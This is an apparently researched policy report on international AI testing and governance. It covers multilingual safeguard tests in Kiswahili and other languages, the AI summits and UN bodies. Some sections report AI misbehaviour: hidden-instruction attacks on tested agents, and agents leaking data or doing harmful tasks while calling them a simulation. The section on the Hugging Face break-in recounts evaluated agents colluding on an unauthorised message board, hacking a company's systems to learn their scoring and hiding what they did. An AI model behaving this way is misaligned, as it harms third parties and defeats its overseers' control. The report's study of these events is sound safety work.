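| Share of tasks passed | Larger model, English | Larger model, Kiswahili | Smaller model, English | Smaller model, Kiswahili |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Openly harmful request (93) | 49% | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| Hidden instruction (38) | 66% | 79% | 8% | 32% |
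| Innocent but easy to mishandle (25) | 68% | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| All tasks (156) | 56% | 51% | 26% | 20% |

Overall, Kiswahili looks only slightly worse, and with so few tasks the difference could be chance. If the tasks were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks would be

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or about 8 percentage points either way for a rate near 50% on 156 tasks. The gap on openly harmful requests is harder to dismiss. Together, the two models refused about 77 of 186 such requests in English and 43 in Kiswahili.

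Scores on hidden instructions were unexpectedly better in Kiswahili than in English. The larger model resisted all 13 hidden fraud instructions in Kiswahili but only about four in English. It may have been more careful in Kiswahili, but it is at least as likely that it treated some of the translated instructions as ordinary text to copy. The testers saw agents do this elsewhere, and it means a model can pass this kind of test because it doesn't understand the attack.

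Human graders also differed between countries. Australia's staff passed the smaller model on 12% of the innocent English tasks, while Japan's passed it on 28%, so differences in scores between languages may partly reflect differences between graders. Korea's team reduced this problem by comparing verdicts task by task. It found 50 cases that passed in English but failed in Korean, and nine that passed in Korean but failed in English, so the weakness is not confined to languages with little training data.

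In one Kiswahili failure relevant to the Nairobi clinic, the larger model agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

This time the organisers hid the automatic verdicts from the annotators, and disagreement between them rose. Two grading models differed from the annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and on 38% and 42% in Kiswahili. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Harder tasks must explain some of the rise since February, but hiding the verdicts may explain some too.

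The automated graders also did worse on the smaller, weaker model. On Kiswahili fraud tasks, their grades differed from the Kenyans' on roughly a fifth of the larger model's attempts and between 40% and 53% of the smaller model's. The smaller model often asked for more information when it should have refused. Usually the graders were too lenient, but one was far too strict on English tasks with hidden instructions to leak data. It passed the larger model 28% of the time, while Japanese staff passed it 84% of the time. An institute that has little money and works in a language with few trained annotators has the strongest reason to automate its grading, but would get some of the least reliable results.

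In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on public benchmarks and varied the settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could process before stopping brought almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers appeared in 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, so the scores may understate what the models could do. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts.

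### What crossed borders, and who ran the models

The institutes exchanged test prompts, translations, code for the simulated tools, models' answers, and people's grades and comments on those answers. This required no real patients' or customers' records and no negotiation over model weights. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are free to download, and the reports mention no transfer of weights for the closed model.

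The exercises avoided personal data, so the transfer rules that would delay the hospitals in Kigali and Jakarta did not apply. This also limited what the institutes could learn. They cannot use invented patient records, for example, to find out whether a model can read a Kenyan doctor's abbreviations. For that, they would have to import real notes or run the test where the notes are held.

The February 2025 prompts are in a public online repository, so a researcher in Nairobi can rerun that exercise without asking Singapore. Developers can also train their models on the prompts. The Nairobi clinic would avoid that risk by keeping its two hundred notes secret.

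In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each member's published role in the three exercises to examine who controlled what. They also coded twelve African evaluation projects, two of which were Kenya's parts in the later exercises. Kenya went from grading Kiswahili answers to writing new tasks, and its staff are co-authors of both reports. But the researchers found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues class this as "extractive collaboration", in which African participants contribute labour or data to work that others control.

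That label seems too harsh for a project with public data and Kenyan co-authors. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role, and the published records do not show whether either country wanted a different one. The underlying complaint is stronger, because nothing in the reports shows that Kenya could repeat the tests on next year's models or decide for itself what counts as a failure. The authors suggest that each participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring.

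Lack of hardware may not be the main obstacle. Among the African projects in the same study, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, evaluated speech recognition with about 20 hours on advanced chips, paid for by a foundation grant. Keeping a team together between grants is harder, and none of the twelve projects had secured computing power beyond its own end date.

### The 2026 guidance

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is voluntary advice for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading.

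Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, then choose a benchmark that measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard. They should score every model's answers by the same rules. How far they should standardise the prompts depends on the purpose of the test. Identical prompts allow a clean comparison, but a model may need different wording to perform at its best. This problem arose in the pilot's reading test.

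Adjusting prompts risks fitting them to the test, so the members suggest splitting the test items into three groups: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. For the Nairobi clinic's two hundred notes, that would leave 40 to 60 for the final score. With 50 notes, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, too wide to distinguish most competing models. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and consider the number of items more important. A small clinic might do better to adjust its prompts on public medical questions and save nearly all its own notes for the final run.

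Other advice comes directly from the joint exercises. Evaluators should check automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample, keep full logs, and start with small runs to catch bugs. They should also look for models that cheat, for example by finding the answers online, and for signs that a model has recognised it is being tested. In July 2025, some agents carried out harmful tasks while remarking that this was only a simulation.

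The document's scope is surprisingly narrow given the members' earlier work. It leaves out tests of safeguards, the subject of the second exercise, and covers agents, the subject of the third, only by referring readers to other publications. It doesn't explain how to translate a test or grade it in several languages, although multilingual testing is the network's most distinctive work. Agents are the next topic, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Alongside the document, France's institute published advice for evaluators with little money, and Canada's discussed which results are too dangerous to publish.

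### Effects on models and their makers

The network has made it easier for laboratories to find out why their scores differ, and it has produced some of the most detailed public evidence on how safeguards fail in Kiswahili. But none of the three reports records a developer delaying, changing or withdrawing a model because of the results.

The design of the exercises made such an effect unlikely. The named models were already public when the institutes tested them, and the network has no power to order a correction. The second report names its two models but hides which model got which scores, so a Kenyan hospital choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 could not use the 31-point difference in Kiswahili to decide. The third report names no models. Anonymity suited a study of methods and probably made cooperation easier, but it removed the pressure a published ranking puts on a company.

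Joint testing has also slowed, while AI development has kept its pace. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no joint exercise after July 2025. The scores therefore describe models that companies have long since replaced, and they are now less useful than the lessons about grading.

### Agreements between individual institutes

Some members have continued testing in pairs. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed up the third exercise with a test of data leakage by three agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which involved no attackers. The agents did twelve routine office, customer-service and personal tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's first day or handling a refund, with access to more information than they needed.

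Each institute built its own version of the test environment to see whether that affected the findings. The institutes also scored correctness and safety separately, which fixed a weakness of the 2025 exercise. An agent that never sent an email got no credit for keeping secrets out of it. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the job but looked up information they did not need or sent information to the wrong people.

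Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026. Their institutes aim to share information about AI capabilities and risks and do joint research, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK government also mentions staff exchanges. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, eighteen months after it helped to found the network. Australian researchers had taken part in the exercises through the national science agency and other organisations, so a country does not need a finished institute to contribute.

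That precedent could help India, which has no seat although the network has tested models in two of its languages. India's closest tie to a member in this field appears to be with Britain. Digital Policy Alert records that in October 2025 the two governments backed a joint centre for responsible AI in health, climate, finance and biological engineering. Ministers reviewed the countries' wider technology cooperation in New Delhi in February 2026, according to India's public broadcaster (News On AIR (2026)). These agreements cover research and industry, but they do not provide for joint testing by the two countries' safety institutes or give India a say in how the network grades models in Hindi.

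Brazil is even further from taking part in joint testing, with no public sign of a testing agreement between a Brazilian body and a member institute. The second and third exercises covered neither Portuguese nor Indonesian, because the organisers chose languages that members' staff could speak. A Brazilian hospital can already send test material to the EU's AI Office under the adequacy decisions, but someone at the Office would have to want to run the test and be able to read the answers.

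## The AI summits and the New Delhi Declaration

India, Brazil and Indonesia are outside the International Network, but all three signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact in February 2026, as did the United States, China and Russia. The Declaration came out of the fourth in a series of government summits on AI. It is not binding and does not contain the words "safety" or "data".

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

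The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Time describes their original purpose as coordinating governments against threats from advanced AI. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of the most capable models. Governments and companies also agreed that states should test such models before release, and several countries then set up AI safety institutes. In Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group of rich countries called for a network of these institutes, and 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments.

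At the Paris summit in February 2025, the agenda widened to include sustainability, human rights and inclusion, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. India, the first developing country to host a summit in the series, broadened the agenda further. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes the Indian summit as a meeting about using existing AI in farming, health care, education and government. About 600,000 people attended, and companies announced more than $200 billion of investment.

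The essays include a count of references to "AI safety" in each summit's declaration:

| Summit | Endorsers | References to "AI safety" |
|---|---|---:|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 |

This is a crude measure, since a declaration can repeat a word without committing anyone to anything. The Bletchley declaration was not binding either.

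### What the signatories agreed to

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) mentions sovereignty once, where the signatories agree to work towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty". A later passage adds respect for national laws. The Declaration does not address data localisation, data transfers or benefit sharing, so it is compatible with both Rwanda's storage rule and Indonesia's promise to recognise American data protection. It mentions only "AI solutions" as crossing borders and says individuals should be able to use them, which for most developing states means importing finished products.

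The New Delhi Declaration replaces safety with a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Signatories recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation. They do not define security, which could mean protecting a model from hackers or protecting a country from the model. Neither meaning clearly covers a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose by mistake, although the words "trustworthy and robust" in the same passage might.

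The New Delhi Declaration uses weak verbs throughout. Its closest approaches to a promise are the statements that signatories "will work to foster shared understanding" and "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". Six times they "recognize" that something matters or exists, and six times they "take note" of an initiative, which in diplomatic usage acknowledges a document without approving it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. If Kenya asked a richer signatory for cheap computing power, the strongest text it could cite would be a sentence recognising "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", which would not oblige the other government to provide any.

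On 10 February, before the summit, EU governments received a draft that differs from the adopted Declaration only in spelling, grammar and a blank for the number of countries (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)*, 2026). One error, "complimentarily" for "complementarity", was still in a Council paper of 13 February published by Table.Media (2026) but was corrected in the adopted version. EU ambassadors had the Declaration on their agenda for 18 February as a "non-binding instrument", according to the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

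The speeches in New Delhi had no effect on the wording. Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, reported that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for AI safety on 19 February, nine days after the draft without the word had reached Brussels. The Council described that draft as "revised", so if negotiators bargained the word away, they did so before it reached Brussels.

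### How many governments signed

India's government planned to release the Declaration on Friday 20 February but published it late on Saturday, probably because it was still collecting signatures. On the Friday, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said he had more than 70 signatures and hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026).

Reports of how many countries and organisations joined the New Delhi Declaration range from 86 to 92, because some count only countries and some signatories joined later. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives the first official figures, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has a slightly longer list. The news agency IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) names the three countries that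 joined in the next few days. The foreign ministry's list adds one more, Colombia.

| Countries | With the two organisations | What had changed |
|---:|---:|---|
| 86 | 88 | Announced on 21 February |
| 87 | 89 | Bangladesh joined |
| 89 | 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala joined by 24 February |
| 90 | 92 | Colombia joined |

The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas. One of the Carnegie India essays reports 92 countries plus these two, which counts the organisations twice.

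Ninety countries signed the declaration, far more than at any other summit in the series, but support was patchy in the regions the summit was meant to bring in. Only 12 of the African Union's 55 members and 5 of ASEAN's 11 signed. Nigeria, South Africa, Malaysia, Vietnam, Pakistan and Argentina did not sign.

### The voluntary initiatives

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a set of principles on access to the basic resources for AI, support for local innovation, and resilient AI systems. All 92 signatories of the Declaration took note of it, but Singh and colleagues found in April that 25 countries and organisations had endorsed it, a low number for a voluntary document. There is no public sign that any country has received computing power or money because of the charter.

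The Global AI Impact Commons is less ambitious than its name suggests. Abhishek Singh, who heads India's AI mission, described it to reporters as "a repository of use cases for AI in key sectors", according to The Decoder. Jibu Elias, a researcher who has worked with the Indian government, wanted the commons to cover datasets, standards and safety norms too. Unlike a collection of use cases, a shared pool of datasets would have forced governments to decide, for example, on what terms a Kenyan hospital's notes could be added and who could train a model on them.

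The Impact Commons exists, and its entries follow a standard format that covers each project's results, its partners, and the money and staff it needed. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African courts are now trying out. According to the entry, the tool's prospects there come from its modest running costs and a shared history of common law.

Singh and colleagues think the commons will need permanent funding and someone to check and update the entries, and they would like it to include failures. (Carnegie India helped to build the commons, which makes its criticisms more persuasive than its praise.) If ten hospitals try a diagnostic tool and only the three where it works write entries, a health ministry reading the commons will see a perfect record. Countries could also use failure reports to warn each other about a dangerous model, and nothing else attached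 to the Declaration would let them do that.

The Trusted AI Commons is the initiative closest to safety work. The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed it as the "AI Safety Commons", and *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, by CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, still uses that name in its agenda. The Declaration describes it as a platform for technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. The OECD, Britain's AI Security Institute, the software organisation Mozilla and others invited developers to submit open-source testing tools by 31 March 2026. They planned to list selected tools in an existing OECD catalogue and described the commons as "forthcoming". It does not appear to have opened since.

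If the commons does open, the Nairobi clinic could gain more from it than from anything else agreed at the summit. With a free testing tool, the clinic could check an open-weight model against its two hundred notes on its own computer, without sending anything abroad. The notes would still have to stay secret, so a commons of this kind is better suited to sharing tools than test items.

Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, made two further voluntary commitments. The first is to publish anonymous, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. A government could use these to learn how its nurses or teachers use AI without obtaining anyone's queries, but each company decides what to publish. The second is to improve testing in under-represented languages. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’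 endorsed at global summit*, this involves working with governments and other organisations on datasets and benchmarks, with "flexibility" over tools and methods. The joint tests in Kiswahili showed how badly developers need such material. A Kenyan university that helped build a dataset or benchmark would still have to negotiate who owned it.

The Declaration also covers a network of scientific institutions, a platform for sharing experience of social programmes, and guidance on retraining workers and saving energy.

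### Did the summits give up on safety?

Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the Declaration was too generic to protect the public. The critics have some support in the fact that the United States signed it, despite saying at the summit that it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for governing AI globally. It presumably saw no such mechanism in the text. Brookings (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal structures.

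Britain's signature is harder to explain. It refused to sign in Paris, saying the statement was unclear on global governance and did too little about AI's effects on national security. A year later it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which has less on governance and only one vague passage on security. Unless that passage was enough to satisfy Britain, its objections in Paris don't fully explain why it refused the first text and signed the second.

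India argues in its defence that countries have to be able to use and examine AI before they can help govern it. Its junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a United Nations meeting in July that the global South must first close "glaring capacity gaps", according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, adds in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that AI now affects so many industries that every country needs a say in decisions about it. The think tank also counts it as an achievement that states in conflict with one another signed the same text.

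Kenya's limited role in the network's joint tests supports the point about capacity. A government that cannot run the models itself has to rely on others to judge whether a system is safe. However, this is a reason to provide computing power, training and money, none of which the signatories in New Delhi promised.

How much the change of subject matters depends on the danger. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable models, so a rule on testing those models before release would need the consent of those two governments much more than Fiji's. Both had already signed at Bletchley, so ninety signatures add little. For a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Kiswahili, Kenya's participation is essential, and lack of access to testing is a large part of the problem. The New Delhi summit could have produced something useful on either danger, but so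 far it has weakened the series' commitment to addressing risks from the most capable models and done little about harms like bad medical advice in Kiswahili.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' scientific review still has "safety" in its title. Governments at Bletchley commissioned it to assess the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had more than 100 expert contributors and came out two weeks before the New Delhi summit. About thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations (which also has a separate scientific panel) nominated advisers. The governments included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so developing states had a much larger part in the review than they have in the International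 Network.

Bengio's group reviewed malicious use of AI, malfunctions and wider effects on society, but did not recommend particular policies. It said governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

International coordination could ease this dilemma, because shared tests and incident reports would bring better evidence sooner, especially to governments that cannot produce their own. It could also make the dilemma harder, because a common rule takes longer to negotiate than a national one and is harder to correct, and a bad one would do damage in more places. That is a reason to begin by sharing evidence, which commits governments to less than a common rule would.

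The review also lends some support to India's emphasis on access. It reported that more than half of people use AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants it to address the participation of developing countries and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026) reported that in October Parmelin called India a key partner for the meeting and backed fair access to the benefits of AI.

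The motto of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) lists its two priorities as AI for innovation, well-being and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development and use of AI. The government expects to spend almost six million francs and says sponsors will have no influence. It has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of carrying out the summit's aims. She directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025.

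Four months before her appointment, Singh and colleagues had suggested that Switzerland start talks on an institution modelled on CERN to audit AI models independently for the whole world. They argued that testing is too expensive for most countries and that big companies and state institutes do most of it. With such a body, Kenya or Indonesia could get results it trusted without building a large laboratory of its own. The body would also need test material from the countries it served, so its founders would have to decide whether to bring material such as patient notes to Geneva or send testers to work with it where it was held. The priorities announced in August leave room for such a proposal but do not include it.

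## The United Nations panel, dialogue and data working group

Every member state, including the many outside the International Network, can take part in the United Nations' work on AI. That work has three tracks, which all grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted by consensus in September 2024.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | Data working group |
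|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | All UN member states, plus companies, academics and civil society | 27 states and 27 non-state members, with others as observers |
| Who approves the text | The experts | The two co-chairs, for the 2026 summary | All 54 members, by consensus |
| Output by early December 2026 | Preliminary report and a brief on an AI incident | Co-chairs' summary | A draft report |
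| Next step | Annual report for May 2027 | New York, 3–4 May 2027 | Report to the General Assembly during its 2026–27 session |

Governments made few firm promises about data in the Compact. They recognised the possible benefits of cross-border data flows and agreed to consult further on how to make those flows trustworthy, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. They left the harder questions to the working group.

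### Forty experts

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its members summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. They publish an annual report and shorter briefs in between, but they do not prescribe policies.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, nominated the Panel's 40 members after an open call. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Guterres called the Panel a "foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", Euronews (2026) reported. Eight members are African, whereas the International Network has one African country among its members. India and Brazil have one member each on the Panel, and Kenya and Indonesia have none. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines,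 and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the separate International AI Safety Report.

Governments disagreed about how independent the Panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence, and they largely prevailed.

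The bloc had a reasonable precedent in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the questions the IPCC examines and approve the summaries of its reports. A government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later. But an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and an AI assessment that took as long would cover models several generations out of date. Approval has also become harder as climate change has become more political.

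There was wide agreement that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke also points out that the founding resolution did not set out how the Panel should write its rules of procedure, which left unsettled how conflicts of interest would be handled and drafts reviewed. Governments were reluctant to let the UN's digital technology office run the secretariat, but the head of that office now coordinates it.

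### The July report

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Much of the report concerns risks that every country faces, but the most important finding for developing states is that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Most UN members therefore rely on AI that they could not have built, cannot examine for themselves and can only partly adapt to local needs.

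The experts say that access to AI tools does not close this gap, because countries also need data, skills and institutions to use the tools safely. In health care, for example, AI tools adapted to local languages already help front-line workers in poorer areas give better care, and general-purpose models save time on paperwork. But about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, so people also consult these general-purpose models for diagnoses, where a convincing mistake can do serious harm. A clinic that has safely used a model to summarise notes for a year has learned little about whether to trust its advice on doses.

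The report also lists data, including data that covers different languages, among the resources concentrated where companies build AI. This is true of finished training sets, but patient notes and recordings of Swahili speakers come from places like Nairobi, so developing states have more control over data than over chips.

The Panel found that dozens of AI governance instruments are already in use, but that they are fragmented and their practical effects are seldom measured. It described the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic". It also repeated the February warning from Bengio's other group about an evidence dilemma.

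These findings contain little that is new to readers who follow AI closely, but they have practical value. A health ministry with nobody to review the research can cite a summary by experts from every region, which a company cannot easily dismiss as one rival government's opinion. The members reached "broad consensus" but do not each endorse every point.

### A test of speed: the Hugging Face break-in

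In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

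The Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. That was about two months after the break-in and a month after METR's investigation, which is remarkably fast for the UN. But thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel released this one before editing was complete.

Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to do so. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that all three came together in this incident. The immediate lesson was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel's deeper concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt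 their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The experts concluded that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can stop more capable ones, and that a local failure could spread across national borders. They did not predict a severe loss of control. They suggested borrowing from aviation and medicine, which use incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but doubted that these would be enough for more capable agents.

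Outsiders can only partly check these conclusions. The Panel summarises existing work and has no power to demand a company's records. Hugging Face could confirm the break-in from its own servers, and it had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. But only OpenAI had the full record of how it had set up the evaluation, what the agents wrote as they reasoned, and how it had trained them. Anyone else who studied that material, including METR, needed the company's cooperation. The Panel's most worrying conclusion, about training methods, therefore depends more than the others on information from OpenAI. Wider research on agents that break their instructions supports that conclusion but cannot show what happened in OpenAI's training.

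Hugging Face also had engineers who could recognise an attack and a public that would listen. If agents broke into a Nairobi clinic's server, the clinic might not notice, and no rule in the Compact would require the developer to tell Kenya. The Panel can write quickly about an incident only after someone has made the facts available.

### The Geneva Dialogue and the road to 2027

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. In an interview before the meeting, Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, said developing countries feared falling so far behind that they might never catch up (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026).

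The proposed themes included "bridging" AI divides, under which the United Nations listed training, access to powerful computers, open-source software, open data and open AI models. A separate theme covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Open data is in slight tension with data sovereignty, since a government may want foreign developers to publish their models while it keeps its own hospital records closed. These positions are compatible because patients, unlike developers who publish a model, have usually not chosen to release their records.

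The meeting produced no negotiated agreement, but the co-chairs published a summary in September. The co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Compact in September 2027. The new co-chairs have a harder task than those in Geneva, who could record a disagreement and move on, because they will need wording that governments accept.

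Governments are already divided over that review. On 25 November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from several states. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence the review before the real discussions had begun. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

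Abstentions do not count against a draft, so 79 votes were enough, although 104 delegations declined to support it. The split was not simply between rich and poor countries. Paraguay voted against, and Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

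Zambia's complaint is the most practical of these. A small ministry has to pay for flights and hotels, and perhaps send the only official who understands the subject, for a two-day meeting that cannot bind anyone. Richer states could solve this cheaply by funding travel and preparation. Without that funding, countries like Zambia will often leave their formally equal seats empty or send a diplomat with no technical support.

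Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, worries about the review's scope and argues that a procedural decision could settle much of the UN's future role in digital technology before the new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. The people who write a standard build their own assumptions into it, and others have to adapt. A review that covered only AI safety, for example, could leave data use to trade negotiations, in which many developing states have less influence.

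### Fifty-four members and the word "sovereignty"

The working group on data governance belongs to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. Its 27 state members include the United States, China, India, Indonesia, Brazil, Rwanda and Tanzania. Kenya is not a member but can attend as an observer. The other 27 seats go to eight people from business, eight from civil society, seven academics and four technical specialists.

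The group may recommend principles for governing data, ways to connect different countries' data systems, ways to share the benefits of data, and options for safe cross-border data flows, under paragraph 48 of the Compact. Its members first argued over the terms of reference. The United States opposed a reference to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, while Indonesia, Brazil, Canada and others wanted to keep the Compact's language. In July 2025 the members settled the dispute by citing paragraph 48 without paraphrasing it.

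Members also disagreed about whether the group should write common principles. At the first meeting, according to the chair's summary published by UNCTAD, the United States said that governments should manage data at the national level, in keeping with state sovereignty, and that the group should mainly share information and build skills. Yet the United States has pressed for promises on data flows in its trade deals, where it negotiates tariffs with one partner at a time. It may not want to negotiate principles in the working group because it is only one of 54 members there.

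Other members used sovereignty to defend control over data. *Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development* (Gurumurthy, 2026) contrasts submissions from Canada, the International Chamber of Commerce and the technology company NTT Data, which favoured freer flows, with those from Indonesia and Iran, which stressed sovereignty. Indonesia had by then agreed in principle to recognise American data protection in return for a lower tariff. Its position in Geneva may reflect what it prefers when no tariff is at stake.

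The rules for recording disagreement may affect the final report more than any speech. The United States wanted to require consensus for every published text, including summaries of dissent. A single dissenting member could then have blocked a summary showing that it stood alone. Under the compromise, the chair may add a note on unresolved issues but must describe the views in a balanced way, without identifying a majority or a minority. If 26 states supported a right to benefit sharing and one opposed it, the chair could not report that split in the note.

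Four smaller teams, each led by one state member and one non-state member, collected evidence between the meetings. Brazil and a business representative led the work on benefit sharing, which drew 23 contributions. These covered social, cultural and environmental benefits as well as financial ones, and the team found that more research is needed on who gains from data. Defining benefits this broadly may make agreement easier, but it also lets a company count a free app as a benefit when a hospital wanted a share of the income.

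The team on cross-border flows, led by Ecuador and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, received 25 contributions. The contributions described conflicting rules, weak infrastructure and unequal power, which can lead to "extractive data flows". The team also listed tools for safer sharing, such as data intermediaries, which are organisations that manage access to data on behalf of those who supply it.

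### A report still in draft

The group had planned six meetings, ending in April 2026. Its first chair, Péter Major of Hungary, died in 2025, and the commission's bureau nominated a Brazilian ambassador, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, as interim chair. Members were due to discuss a "zero draft", the first full version of the report, in June 2026. They then scheduled an eighth meeting for 4 and 5 November to continue preparing the report, according to UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). No final report had appeared by early December.

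The delay may not count as a missed deadline, because the General Assembly asked for the report by its 81st session, which runs until September 2027. The South Centre's *Input to CSTD Inter-Sessional Panel Meeting on Data Governance for Development* (2026) shows that the parent commission has chosen data governance as its main theme for 2026–27. The report would therefore still be of interest next year.

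The zero draft addresses AI directly in one sentence, which says that AI systems depend on "data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability" and calls for coordinated governance of data and AI. Few governments would object to that, but it would not help the Nairobi clinic decide whether to send its notes abroad.

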